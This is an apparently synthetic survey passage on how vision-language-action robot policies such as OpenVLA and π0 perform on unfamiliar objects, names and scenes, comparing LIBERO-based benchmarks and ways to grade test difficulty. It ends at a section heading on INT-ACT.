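# Vision-language-action robot policies outside their training data: failures, tests and retrieval-based remedies

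## Vision-language-action policies and what lies outside their training data

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy is a neural network that controls a robot. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the black bowl on the stove", and outputs movements of the arm and gripper. Most VLA policies start as a vision-language model (VLM), a network that is trained on images and text, mostly from the web, and answers in text. Developers then train it on demonstrations, which are recordings of a robot completing a task, usually while a person steers it by remote control. They hope the web training will help the robot handle things that no demonstration contained.

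The first policy to be called "vision-language-action" was Google's RT-2, from July 2023. Lee (2026) recounts in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* that Google's staff steered 13 robots through more than 130,000 kitchen tasks over 17 months. None of the recordings involved Taylor Swift. Even so, when someone asked the robot to bring a Coke can to her, it picked up the can and carried it towards her photograph, although pictures of Snoop Dogg and Tom Cruise lay on the same counter. Later policies kept the basic design. Their responses to unfamiliar things vary greatly depending on what is unfamiliar.

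### From images and words to movement

*OpenVLA* (2024) describes an open-source policy with seven billion parameters. A vision encoder divides the camera image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small network called a projector converts these lists into the form the language model uses for words. The language model, Llama 2, then processes the patches and the instruction as one sequence.

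The underlying model produces only text tokens, so robot movements must be encoded as tokens. In OpenVLA, an action consists of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. OpenVLA divides the range of each number into 256 bins and uses the 256 least used tokens in the vocabulary to represent them. The policy outputs seven tokens, the arm moves slightly, and the policy receives a new image. This cycle repeats about six times a second.

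Binning works badly on robots that need many commands per second. At short intervals each action is almost the same as the one before, so a network can reach a low training error by copying its last token. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, isolated the effect with a toy problem in which a small network had to draw a smooth curve through four given points. When they sampled the same curves more finely, from 25 steps up to 800, the error climbed steeply until the network simply repeated its first value. Their remedy takes a chunk (a run of future actions that the policy predicts together), compresses it with the discrete cosine transform used in JPEG images, and writes the few coefficients that matter as a short string of tokens.

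Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, did without action tokens. They attached a 300-million-parameter "action expert" to a three-billion-parameter VLM and had it output 50 future actions at once as continuous numbers, by a method called flow matching. During training they mix a recorded chunk $A$ with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1,$$

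and the network learns, given the images, the instruction and the robot's joint angles, which direction leads from the noise towards the recorded chunk. In use, the policy starts from pure noise and follows the learned direction in ten small steps. This is fast and precise enough for control at up to 50 commands per second.

According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), most current policies combine a VLM backbone of two to four billion parameters with either a continuous action head or discrete tokens. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam (2026) reports that most recent policies have three to seven billion parameters in total, while a newer group has under one billion and runs on consumer graphics cards.

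The training principle is imitation. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(a_{t:t+H},\,o_t,\,\ell)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \log \pi_{\theta}(a_{t:t+H}\mid o_t,\ell).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $o_t$ the images and joint positions at time $t$, $\ell$ the instruction, $a_{t:t+H}$ the chunk of actions the demonstrator's robot performed next, and $\theta$ the weights of the network. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Nothing in the formula refers to objects or meanings. If the bowl always starts in the same spot, that spot predicts the right movement as well as the word "bowl" does, and a policy can score equally well using either. A cue that predicts the right action in the training data but not elsewhere is called a shortcut.

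Vision-language-action policies are first pretrained on a broad mixture of robot data, with 970,000 real-robot demonstrations for OpenVLA and more than 10,000 hours of data for π0. They are then fine-tuned on a much smaller set of demonstrations from the robot or simulator in which they will work. OpenVLA's pretraining data contains no simulated robots, so its scores in a simulator depend heavily on fine-tuning.

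Five policies recur in the experiments on this subject. OpenVLA (2024) outputs one action at a time as bin tokens. π0 (2024) outputs chunks of continuous actions by flow matching, while π0-FAST (2025) outputs compressed tokens instead. OpenVLA-OFT (2025) is OpenVLA fine-tuned with a different recipe, from Kim, Finn and Liang's *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). It outputs eight continuous actions in one pass and generates actions 26 times faster than OpenVLA. π0.5 (2025) extends π0 with far more varied training data, including web images. Black and colleagues tested it on cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from that data.

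### LIBERO, and why its standard test is easy to pass

Most comparisons between these policies take place in LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm handles household objects. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built it for a different purpose. They were studying lifelong learning, where a robot learns tasks one after another, loses access to the earlier data, and may forget old skills while picking up new ones. Their 130 tasks each come with 50 demonstrations. VLA researchers mostly use four suites of ten tasks:

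- LIBERO-Spatial: always put a bowl on a plate, but there are two identical bowls and only their location tells them apart.
- LIBERO-Object: pick up and place a different object in each task.
- LIBERO-Goal: the same objects in the same layout, with a different goal each time.
- LIBERO-Long: longer tasks with several steps and varied scenes.

VLA researchers fine-tune on all ten tasks of a suite together, instead of in the original sequence, and then test on the same ten. The suite names are therefore a little misleading. "Object" means that the ten tasks differ in their objects, not that the test contains an object missing from the demonstrations.

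The success rate is the share of episodes (single attempts from a given starting scene) in which the simulator's goal condition comes true. Kim and colleagues collected these figures, in percent:

| Policy, fine-tuned on LIBERO | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 84.7 | 88.4 | 79.2 | 53.7 | 76.5 |
| π0-FAST | 96.4 | 96.8 | 88.6 | 60.2 | 85.5 |
| π0 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 95.8 | 85.2 | 94.2 |
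| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 94.5 | 97.1 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. OpenVLA-OFT reaches 97.1 using a second camera on the wrist and readings of the robot's own state, which OpenVLA lacks. With OpenVLA's inputs it averages 95.3, so the recipe accounts for most of the gain. Kim and colleagues also tested several checkpoints of each OpenVLA-OFT run and reported the best, which slightly inflates the result.

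A larger reservation is that LIBERO's test scenes closely resemble its training scenes. Liu and colleagues print the scene file for one task, in which the robot opens a drawer and puts a bowl in it. The file confines the bowl's starting point to a square 0.05 units on a side, about five centimetres, and fixes its orientation. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, describe the differences between training and test scenes as too small to notice by eye. Black and colleagues, introducing π0.5, observe that researchers still typically evaluate VLA policies in surroundings close to their training data. A score of 97 percent is therefore good evidence that a policy has learned the demonstrated tasks, but little evidence of anything else. Kadam's survey also notes policies with near-perfect scores that fail after small changes to the scene.

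### What can change in a task

Zhou and colleagues supply a notation that makes "close to the training data" precise. A task is a triple

$$\mathcal{T} = (l, e, G), \qquad e = (\mathcal{W}, \mathcal{O}, R_0),$$

where $l$ is the instruction, $e$ the environment and $G$ the success condition. The environment in turn consists of the visual surroundings $\mathcal{W}$, the objects $\mathcal{O}$ and their starting layout $R_0$. Take "put the black bowl on the stove". The sentence is $l$; the bowl, the stove and whatever else stands on the table make up $\mathcal{O}$; $R_0$ fixes where they stand; and $G$ becomes true once the bowl rests on the stove. The standard LIBERO test keeps $l$, $\mathcal{W}$, $\mathcal{O}$ and $G$ exactly as in training and shifts $R_0$ slightly.

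One more thing matters, which the triple does not show directly: whether the robot must now move differently. Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, build their classification around it. They call a change visual if it alters the initial images, semantic if it alters the instruction, and behavioural if an expert would have to act differently. A change can be several of these at once, and they distinguish 22 types in all. For present purposes five kinds of novelty are enough:

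| Kind of novelty | Example, starting from "put the black bowl on the stove" | What differs for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| New surface | The bowl is orange; the instruction stays as it was | Image |
| New name for a known object | The same black bowl, but the instruction calls it a "dark dish" | Words |
| New kind of object | A saucepan replaces the bowl, and the instruction names it | Image, words and usually movement |
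| New position | The bowl stands at the far end of the table | Image and movement |
| New motion | "Turn the black bowl upside down" | Words and movement |

When only the surface or the name is new, the movement from the demonstrations still works, so a policy that fails has most likely failed to recognise the object or to ground the instruction, which means linking a word in it to the right object in the image. A new position or motion may require actions that no demonstration contains, and looking up what an object is will not provide them.

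Published tests classify these changes differently. *OpenVLA* classifies unseen object positions as "motion" and unseen target objects as "semantic", while the taxonomy counts a new object as visual, semantic and behavioural at once. Zhou and colleagues include size with colour and texture in their "object" changes, although a larger bowl may need a different grip. Two papers that report results on "new objects" may therefore have tested quite different things.

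### The porcelain bowl

A running example comes from *VLA²*, in which Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave LIBERO's black bowl a blue-and-white porcelain pattern and renamed it to match. The instruction became "put the blue white porcelain bowl on the stove".

In the notation, $l$ and the appearance of one member of $\mathcal{O}$ have changed. The surroundings and layout are the same, and $G$ still requires a bowl on the stove. Zhao and colleagues changed only appearances and names, so the old reach, grasp and placement would still succeed. The example thus combines a new surface with a new name and includes none of the other three kinds. The taxonomy classifies this combination as a changed property that appears in both the image and the instruction but does not affect the behaviour.

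### New to which data?

Researchers call a task out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data a policy was trained on. The phrase is incomplete until it names the data. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Robot Generalization in Training Data via Retrieval-Augmented VLMs*, give a definition that makes the dependence explicit. Fix a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. A demonstration in it can match a test task visually, if its first image could have come from the test's own starting scenes, and behaviourally, if its recorded actions would be the right ones for the test. Then:

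- the task is in-distribution relative to $\mathcal{D}$ if some demonstration matches in both ways;
- it requires visual generalisation if some demonstration has the right actions but none matches in both ways;
- it requires behavioural generalisation if no demonstration has the right actions.

Their example is the task "put the lemon on the plate". Slightly different lighting keeps the task in-distribution. It becomes out-of-distribution visually if extra objects are on the table, and behaviourally if the objects are moved.

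By this standard, the porcelain bowl requires visual generalisation relative to the LIBERO demonstrations. The new name does not count, because the definition excludes changes that affect only the wording, on the ground that language models can handle them more easily. That exclusion is questionable here, because the earlier taxonomy, which shares several authors, found that open-source VLA policies often struggle with semantic changes despite their web-scale language training. It seems safer to track the object's name and appearance separately.

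At least three datasets could serve as $\mathcal{D}$, and how far the porcelain bowl falls outside $\mathcal{D}$ depends on which one is meant. The fine-tuning set has a few hundred simulated demonstrations per suite. It contains the stove, the word "stove", a bowl of the right shape and the required motion, but not the porcelain pattern or the phrase "blue white porcelain bowl". The robot pretraining set might contain a patterned bowl, but it has nearly a million recordings, too many to check by hand. Gao, Sadigh and colleagues automate the search by retrieving the most similar demonstrations and having a VLM compare them with the test. The comparison was 92.5 percent accurate on one family of tasks and less accurate where the visual differences were subtle.

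The third dataset is the web data used to train the VLM backbone. *OpenVLA* notes that the developers of its vision encoders and of Llama 2 have not released details of their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes blue-and-white porcelain, but it would be surprising if it did not. Probably only the simulator's rendering of the bowl is new to the backbone. The fine-tuned policy, however, was not trained on any demonstration that linked that pattern or that phrase to a reach and a grasp.

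Robot training also alters what the backbone learned from web data. OpenVLA's developers updated all of its weights, including the vision encoder's, because freezing the encoder in early trials cut average success from 80.0 to 46.7 percent. RT-2-X, a 55-billion-parameter relative of RT-2, was trained on a mixture of web and robot data, and it did better than OpenVLA on the semantic tests. Even so, the policies used web knowledge at best some of the time. When OpenVLA's developers repeated the Taylor Swift task, RT-2-X succeeded in three of five attempts and OpenVLA in two. Of two policies without a web-trained VLM, Octo never succeeded but RT-1-X succeeded twice, so OpenVLA's two successes may not have depended on web knowledge. RT-2-X and OpenVLA both succeeded in all five attempts at moving an orange near a brown chip bag. Five attempts per task are very few, but the results are consistent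 with a policy that can perform the motion but sometimes fails to identify what the instruction refers to.

A task can be out-of-distribution without being hard. Zhao and colleagues ran each policy 50 times on the porcelain-bowl task and measured success rates of 52 percent for OpenVLA, 88 for OpenVLA-OFT, 92 for π0 and 98 for π0-FAST, all fine-tuned on the original LIBERO data. Only OpenVLA's figure is far below its average on LIBERO-Goal. Listing what has changed in a task does not predict how far a policy's success rate will fall, so Zhao and colleagues arranged their altered scenes into Easy, Medium and Hard levels and measured each one.

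## Building a simulated test with graded difficulty

A graded test needs tasks that are new to the policy and a way to order them from easy to hard. A designer can check novelty against the training data before running any episodes, but ordering the tasks is harder. Published benchmarks order them by a person's judgement of how unfamiliar the objects are, by how many existing policies fail, or by how strongly the designer disturbs the scene. These three methods can rank the same tasks very differently.

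### Checking a test against the training data

A person can do the check by hand for LIBERO, since each suite has ten tasks and the scene files list every object. For larger datasets, RADAR, the automated search by Gao and colleagues, classifies a test task as in-distribution, visually new or behaviourally new.

RADAR first looks for the demonstrations most similar to the test. It feeds the test's first image and instruction into an existing VLA policy and reads out some of its internal activations as a list of numbers, called an embedding. It does the same for every demonstration and keeps the 20 whose embeddings are closest to the test's. The policy doesn't need to be able to do the task or to have been trained on the dataset.

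Using a robot policy for this, rather than an ordinary image-matching network, makes the search sensitive to movement. With the instruction "put utensil on plate", replacing a knife on the table with a fork or a spoon that had the same handle changed the embedding by a distance of 0.021 or 0.064, while moving the knife changed it by 0.145. The search can still go wrong when a scene looks very different. After a series of edits that ended with a granite counter, the distance exceeded that of the moved knife, so RADAR could miss a demonstration with exactly the right movement.

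A VLM then compares the test with each retrieved demonstration. It checks for three kinds of visual difference (image quality and lighting, the look of the objects in the task, and the look of everything else) and four kinds of behavioural difference (object positions, object shapes, object types, and physical changes such as clutter in the way). Any behavioural difference makes the pair a behavioural mismatch. RADAR then classifies the test by its best match. If at least one demonstration has no differences, the test is in-distribution. If none does, but at least one has only visual differences, the test is visually new.

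With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the VLM, RADAR correctly classified 92.5 percent of pick-and-place tests, 72.8 percent of tests that involved unzipping a lunch bag and 55.2 percent of those that involved folding a dress. Guessing would be right about 33 percent of the time. RADAR's errors are more often tests wrongly called familiar, because one mistaken comparison out of 20 is enough to give a test that label. Requiring two matching demonstrations raised accuracy on dress folding to 71.0 percent but lowered it on pick-and-place to 84.7 percent. Most LIBERO tasks are pick-and-place with rigid objects, so the original one-match rule suits them better.

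The audit can also correct a benchmark's labels. In a dataset of over a million demonstrations, RADAR found people in the background of test scenes that human testers had classed as in-distribution. On Bridge V2, a public dataset, it found no demonstration of the exact behaviour in any of 35 test tasks. Those tasks were "close to training" only when compared with a small set of extra demonstrations that the benchmark's builders had mixed in.

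RADAR ignores changes that affect only an instruction's wording. A designer can check for these with just a list of the nouns in the fine-tuning instructions. Zhao and colleagues extracted such a list automatically for their own system.

Developers often keep their pretraining data secret, so a test designer can audit only the fine-tuning set. Gao and colleagues' definitions allow this, but the designer should describe the result as "new relative to the LIBERO demonstrations", not "unseen". The pretraining data may have included porcelain bowls, so a policy's success with one is weak evidence of generalisation. Failures are easier to interpret, because earlier exposure is unlikely to have caused them. Secret data also makes it harder to compare policies from different developers. It matters much less when the same frozen policy runs with and without a remedy, because both runs share whatever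 the policy learned before.

### Grading by conceptual distance

Zhao and colleagues built their three levels by replacing objects in LIBERO-Spatial and LIBERO-Goal. Each level is meant to move the concepts further from the training data while keeping the required movements about the same. On Easy, the black bowl turns orange. On Medium, LIBERO's white bowl and white cabinet replace the black bowl and the wooden cabinet, and the wine bottle turns sky blue and is called "the blue bottle". On Hard, the white cabinet stays, the bowl has a porcelain pattern, butter replaces cream cheese, and the wine bottle looks like a bottle of Moutai, a well-known Chinese liquor, and is named accordingly. The instructions on Hard also call the plate a "saucer".

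The average success rates of the fine-tuned policies, in percent, over 50 episodes per task:

| Policy | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.8 | 95.4 | 47.4 |
| π0 | 97.2 | 86.0 | 60.0 |
| π0-FAST | 98.0 | 75.2 | 45.8 |
| OpenVLA | 85.0 | 66.7 | 32.0 |

All four policies do at least as well on Easy as on unmodified LIBERO-Spatial. The drop from Easy to Medium may partly reflect a change of task suite, because the example that Zhao and colleagues print for Easy comes from LIBERO-Spatial, while the Medium and Hard examples come from LIBERO-Goal. If the full levels follow that pattern, the right baseline for Medium is LIBERO-Goal, where OpenVLA and π0-FAST already scored lower than on LIBERO-Spatial (79.2 and 88.6 on LIBERO-Goal). Against that baseline, OpenVLA-OFT drops 2.5 points on Medium and the other three drop between 10 and 13. On Hard, every policy drops between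 36 and 51 points.

The Hard averages conceal enormous differences between tasks:

| Hard task | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the stove | 100 | 98 | 96 | 96 |
| Open the middle drawer of the white cabinet | 100 | 94 | 62 | 40 |
| Open the top drawer and put the blue white porcelain bowl inside | 92 | 66 | 72 | 14 |
| Put the blue white porcelain bowl on the stove | 88 | 92 | 98 | 52 |
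| Put the blue white porcelain bowl on top of the white cabinet | 82 | 68 | 90 | 30 |
| Push the saucer to the front of the stove | 8 | 88 | 6 | 84 |
| Put the blue white porcelain bowl on the saucer | 0 | 16 | 34 | 2 |
| Put the moutai on the rack | 0 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Put the moutai on top of the white cabinet | 4 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Put the butter in the blue white porcelain bowl | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

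OpenVLA-OFT's score of 47.4 is the average of five tasks at 82 or above and five at 8 or below. The policy can evidently handle the porcelain bowl, since it puts the bowl on the stove in 88 percent of episodes, but it never puts the bowl on the saucer.

The rows are reordered from the original table to separate two groups of tasks. In the first five tasks, every object keeps its old noun, so the "blue white porcelain bowl" is still a bowl and the "white cabinet" is still a cabinet. In the last five, a noun changes: "plate" becomes "saucer", "wine bottle" becomes "moutai" and "cream cheese" becomes "butter". OpenVLA-OFT averages 92.4 on the first group and 2.4 on the second, π0-FAST 83.6 and 8.4, π0 83.6 and 36.4, and OpenVLA 46.4 and 17.6. Zhao and colleagues instead group the tasks by the number of new items in the instruction, which predicts the results less well. For example, OpenVLA-OFT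 scores 82 on the bowl-on-cabinet task, which has two new items, and 0 on moutai-on-rack, which has one.

The saucer is the most informative case because only the plate's name seems to change. Zhao and colleagues describe "saucer" as a synonym and list no change to the plate's appearance. When the task is to push the saucer, OpenVLA succeeds in 84 percent of episodes, while OpenVLA-OFT, the stronger policy on nearly everything else, succeeds in 8 percent. OpenVLA's success rate falls to 2 percent when it has to put the bowl on the saucer. One possible reason is that only one of the ten LIBERO-Goal instructions begins with "push", so a policy can pick the right movement without understanding "saucer". Three instructions begin with "put the bowl on", so a policy needs the last noun to tell them apart. This would fit the results for OpenVLA and π0, but it doesn't explain why OpenVLA-OFT and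 π0-FAST fail even when the verb is enough to identify the task.

Butter is also a poor test item because even people struggle to identify it in the low-resolution image, to which Zhao and colleagues attribute its scores. Their own system scores only 22 percent on it, even with web retrieval. Near-zero scores on such an item are weak evidence of how well a policy handles new concepts. A designer could have found the problem by first asking a few people to point at the butter, and then replaced the item.

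Grading by conceptual distance lets a reader see what changed at each level and question the choice. But the distance is a person's estimate, and it may not match how hard the task is for a policy. A person would consider a bottle of Moutai a bigger departure from a wine bottle than a saucer is from a plate, yet OpenVLA-OFT fails almost completely at both.

### Grading by how many policies fail

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, let existing policies decide what is difficult. They started from LIBERO's 40 tasks and generated 14,000 altered versions by changing one of seven factors at a time:

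- Camera: the outside camera moves up to twice as far away, swings around the scene, or tilts by 2 to 10 degrees.
- Robot start: the arm's joints begin at different angles.
- Language: a language model rewrites the instruction.
- Light: the colour, direction, highlights or shadows change.
- Background: the walls, floor or table get a new texture.
- Noise: the images suffer blur, fog or distortion.
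- Layout: extra objects appear, or the target object stands somewhere else.

They then discarded tasks that most baseline policies could solve, balanced the rest and kept 10,030. Four reference policies (OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0-FAST and UniVLA, another open policy built on a seven-billion-parameter VLM) attempted each task. Tasks that all four solved are level 1, tasks that three solved are level 2, and so on up to level 5, which none solved.

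The success rates by factor, in percent, for policies trained only on standard LIBERO data:

| Factor changed | OpenVLA | UniVLA | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.8 | 1.8 | 13.8 | 65.1 | 10.4 | 56.4 |
| Robot start | 3.5 | 46.2 | 6.0 | 21.6 | 38.7 | 31.9 |
| Language | 23.0 | 69.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 70.5 | 79.5 |
| Light | 8.1 | 69.0 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 76.8 | 88.7 |
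| Background | 34.8 | 81.0 | 81.4 | 73.2 | 93.6 | 93.3 |
| Noise | 15.2 | 21.2 | 79.0 | 74.4 | 49.9 | 75.8 |
| Layout | 28.5 | 31.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 | 69.9 | 74.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 42.9 | 53.6 | 61.6 | 55.8 | 69.6 |

Changes to the camera and to the robot's starting pose hurt performance most, while a new background has little effect on the stronger policies. Results can also depend heavily on equipment. The camera tests move only the outside camera, so a policy that also has a wrist camera keeps one familiar view. In these tests, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 56.4 percent of the time with a wrist camera and 10.4 percent without one.

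Rewriting the instructions has little effect, even though some of the rewrites are severe. One version of "push the plate to the front of the stove" calls the plate a "flat surface used for holding food" and never uses the word "stove". But a high language score may only mean that the policy ignores language, since OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on LIBERO-Object when Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank.

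Basing the levels on policies' results removes the designer's guesswork, but it ties difficulty to the weaknesses of four policies from 2024 and 2025. UniVLA solved only 1.8 percent of the camera tasks. If the levels come from the same runs as the table, at most 1.8 percent of camera tasks can be level 1, however small the camera movement, compared with up to 69 percent of lighting tasks. A low overall score at level 5 could therefore mean that a policy is bad at hard tasks or at camera changes.

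The levels also fit newer policies less well. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports success rates of 80.4 percent at level 1 and 53.3 percent at level 5. Its policy thus solves more than half of the tasks that all four reference policies failed, and fails about a fifth of those that all four solved. Higher levels are still harder on average, but the differences between levels are much smaller than their definition suggests.

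The best totals have risen quickly. OpenVLA-OFT's 69.6 was the highest in 2025 among policies that had not trained on LIBERO-Plus data. *CogACT2* (2026) reports 94.6, and 84.4 for π0.5. Other policies tested in 2026 have totals below 94.6:

- *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 for a "world action model", a policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change. It scores 96.2 on new robot starts but only 60.9 on camera changes and 58.4 on layout.
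- Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSeed*, measured 80.03 for a version of ABot-M0, a policy with a four-billion-parameter VLM. Its weakest factor is the robot's starting pose, at 60.8.
- *NF-VLA* (2026) reports 72.6, although the policy reaches 98.35 on standard LIBERO.
- *Leap-VLA* totals 69.2. It does well on camera changes (77.2) and poorly on light (53.5) and background (55.6), the reverse of the usual pattern.

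It is therefore hard to tell from a policy's total which changes it can handle, or to predict that total from a near-perfect score on standard LIBERO. Small differences between totals are even less informative. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) tests its own policies on a 15 percent sample (1,506 tasks), which leaves an uncertainty of about two points either way at these success rates, and compares the scores with published results from other runs. Most papers also run each altered task only once. Ma and colleagues found duplicate results for 101 tasks in their output, and three had conflicting outcomes. This roughly suggests that single runs are fairly repeatable for that policy, though the duplicates were not a planned test.

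More varied training data can also raise scores. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 demonstrations with altered cameras, lights, textures and other features, using settings that did not overlap with the test. Fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT on them raised its total score from 67.9 to 79.5 and its camera score from 55.6 to 92.8. The new data did not vary the robot's starting state, and the score for that change rose only from 21.7 to 30.3. A policy fine-tuned this way has trained on the kinds of change in the test, so its total shouldn't be ranked with the others.

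LIBERO-Plus has a more basic limitation for cases like the porcelain bowl, because none of its seven factors changes what the target object looks like. The layout tests add other objects or move the target, but Fei and colleagues specify that the target itself stays the same. Of the five kinds of novelty, the benchmark covers new positions and, through some of the rewritten instructions, new names. It does not include new surfaces on the target or new kinds of object, so a policy could score 94.6 and still fail to recognise a Moutai bottle.

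Earlier simulated tests are narrower still. By Fei and colleagues' count, INT-ACT varies only layout and language and AGNOSTOS only layout.

### Grading by strength of intervention

A designer can also increase a single disturbance by set amounts. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies 22 perturbations to the 40 LIBERO tasks, each at three severities. Ten affect the camera images, four the instruction, three the robot's readings of its own joints and gripper, three the commands sent to the motors, and two the objects in the scene. For example, motion blur covers 5, 9 or 15 pixels, and the camera turns by up to 5, 10 or 15 degrees. Commands arrive one, three or five steps late. Typing errors affect 3, 10 or 24 percent of the characters in the instruction.

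Each altered episode has a clean counterpart with the same task and starting state. With five starting states per task, that makes 40 × 22 × 3 × 5 = 13,200 altered episodes per policy and 200 clean ones. Chen and colleagues summarise the loss as relative robustness,

$$RR = \frac{SR_{\text{pert}}}{SR_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $SR_{\text{pert}}$ is the success rate over all altered episodes and $SR_{\text{clean}}$ the rate over the clean ones. A policy that falls from 80 to 40 percent has an RR of 50 percent, and so does one that falls from 100 to 50.

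| Policy | Clean | Altered | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 59.5 | 62.3 |
| CogACT | 94.0 | 58.3 | 62.1 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 48.6 | 52.6 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 39.7 | 50.2 |

GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA tie on clean tasks but differ by almost eight points on altered ones. The ratio helps compare policies with different clean-task performance, but it depends on the mix of perturbations. Ten of the 22 perturbations affect the camera images, so a policy that handles image changes badly loses far more than one that handles object changes badly.

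The three severities are most useful for showing how a policy fails, which an average over them would hide. Under motion blur, π0.5's success rate falls from 65.0 percent at the mildest setting to 34.5 and then 0.5 percent, while TBD-VLA stays near 65 percent throughout. Adding one irrelevant clause to the instruction cuts OpenVLA-OFT to 0.5 percent, so stronger versions can barely lower it further. π0.5 stays around 70 percent with one, two or three such clauses.

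Some of the results are hard to believe as they stand. JPEG compression at quality 90 is close to invisible, yet it lowers π0.5's score from 97.0 to 74.5 percent and AVA-VLA's from 95.0 to 61.0. Noise of 0.01 radians in the joint readings, about half a degree, lowers π0.5's score by 21 points. π0.5 also scores higher as irrelevant objects are added to the scene: 75.5 percent with one, 82.0 with three and 93.0 with five. Each figure comes from 200 episodes, so chance alone can't produce a rise of that size. Chen and colleagues suggest that reversals can come from chance, from particular tasks or from lucky side effects on the robot's path. A simpler possibility is that the altered runs differ from the clean ones in something besides the named perturbation. Chen and colleagues report that some OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 results carry the identifier of an older version of the test specification, though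 GR00T-N1.7 and TBD-VLA show the same large losses at the mildest settings.

A simple control would show whether the perturbation code itself causes failures. The designer runs the code with its strength set to zero and checks that the success rate matches the clean one. Without this control, comparisons between policies in *LIBERO-MOR* are probably still informative, since all seven went through the same procedure, but the claim that mild disturbances lower the success rate by at least 20 percentage points is much less secure.

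Severity levels are also not comparable across types of change. Fifteen degrees of camera rotation and five irrelevant objects are both "severity 3", but they are not necessarily equally severe. The approach works best for changes that vary by degree. There is no obvious scale between a wine bottle and a bottle of Moutai, and none of the 22 perturbations changes the target object's appearance.

### Separating a new look from a new name

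The Hard level's main defect is that it changes looks and names together, so its zeros could have either cause. A two-by-two design separates them. For "put the wine bottle on the rack", the four conditions are:

| | Original bottle | Moutai bottle |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the wine bottle on the rack" | Control | New look only |
| "Put the moutai on the rack" | New name only | Both (the Hard task) |

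Zhao and colleagues measured only the bottom right cell, where π0 scored 44 and the other three policies scored 0. If OpenVLA-OFT scored near its usual level with the Moutai bottle under the old name, and near zero with the original bottle under the new name, then the new name would be causing the failure and the new look would be harmless. The saucer results make this outcome likely for OpenVLA-OFT, but they come from a different object and movement.

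Two of the four instructions are strictly false, since a wine bottle isn't Moutai, though a person would probably still follow them correctly with only one bottle on the table. A more careful designer could choose a name that is true of both objects and absent from the training instructions, such as "the alcohol", but this would test an easier word than a brand name. The new name must also not fit anything else in the scene. For example, "dish" would be a bad replacement for "bowl" in LIBERO-Goal because it could also mean the plate on the same table.

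The design can also show whether the two changes make each other worse. Write $s_{00}$ for the success rate in the control condition, $s_{10}$ for the new look alone, $s_{01}$ for the new name alone and $s_{11}$ for both. If each change removes a fixed proportion of successes regardless of the other, then

$$s_{11} = \frac{s_{10}\,s_{01}}{s_{00}}.$$

With invented success rates of 96 percent for the control, 80 percent for the new look and 60 percent for the new name, the predicted rate for both changes together is 50 percent. A measured rate of 20 percent would mean that the policy usually succeeds when either the look or the name is familiar, but usually fails when neither is. In that case, a remedy that restores only one of them might be enough.

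Fei and colleagues ran this kind of test on pairs of LIBERO-Plus factors, using OpenVLA-OFT and 2,000 runs per condition. They report a covariance, which has the same sign as $s_{11}s_{00} - s_{10}s_{01}$. The covariance was consistently negative, so two disturbances together did more harm than their separate effects predict. They left out language because the policy's apparent tolerance of rewritten instructions was misleading, so it is still unknown whether a new look and a new name compound each other in the same way. VLABench, another simulated benchmark, tests unseen object categories and unseen textures separately. This helps isolate the effect of an object's look, but the benchmark does not test changes of look and name together.

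The bowl needs the same four conditions with a new noun, such as "basin", because "blue white porcelain bowl" contains the old one. Every condition should use the same starting scenes, as *LIBERO-MOR* does, and the same collision shape, the invisible outline the simulator uses to calculate contact. Otherwise, changing the object's appearance can also change how the robot must grasp it. The Medium level may have this problem because it replaces the bowl and cabinet with others from LIBERO's stock instead of repainting them. With 50 episodes per condition, one object takes 200 episodes per policy, less than half of the 500 that Zhao and colleagues ran for the Hard level.

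## Scoring the runs: recognition errors, movement errors and chance

OpenVLA-OFT scored zero out of 50 on putting the Moutai bottle on the rack. It may have reached for the wrong object, or reached for the bottle and failed to pick it up. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these errors, but they need different remedies. Showing a policy which object to pick up won't help if it already reaches for the right one and fails to pick it up.

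*FIT-MAC* (2026) documents both recognition and movement errors in one system, where an object detector finds candidate objects and a VLM selects one for the robot. When asked for the bowl next to the cookie box, the VLM selected a different bowl, and the robot grasped that one. In another episode, the VLM selected the right bowl, but the gripper repeatedly failed to grasp it. Better selection would have prevented only the first failure.

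### INT-ACT and its three measures

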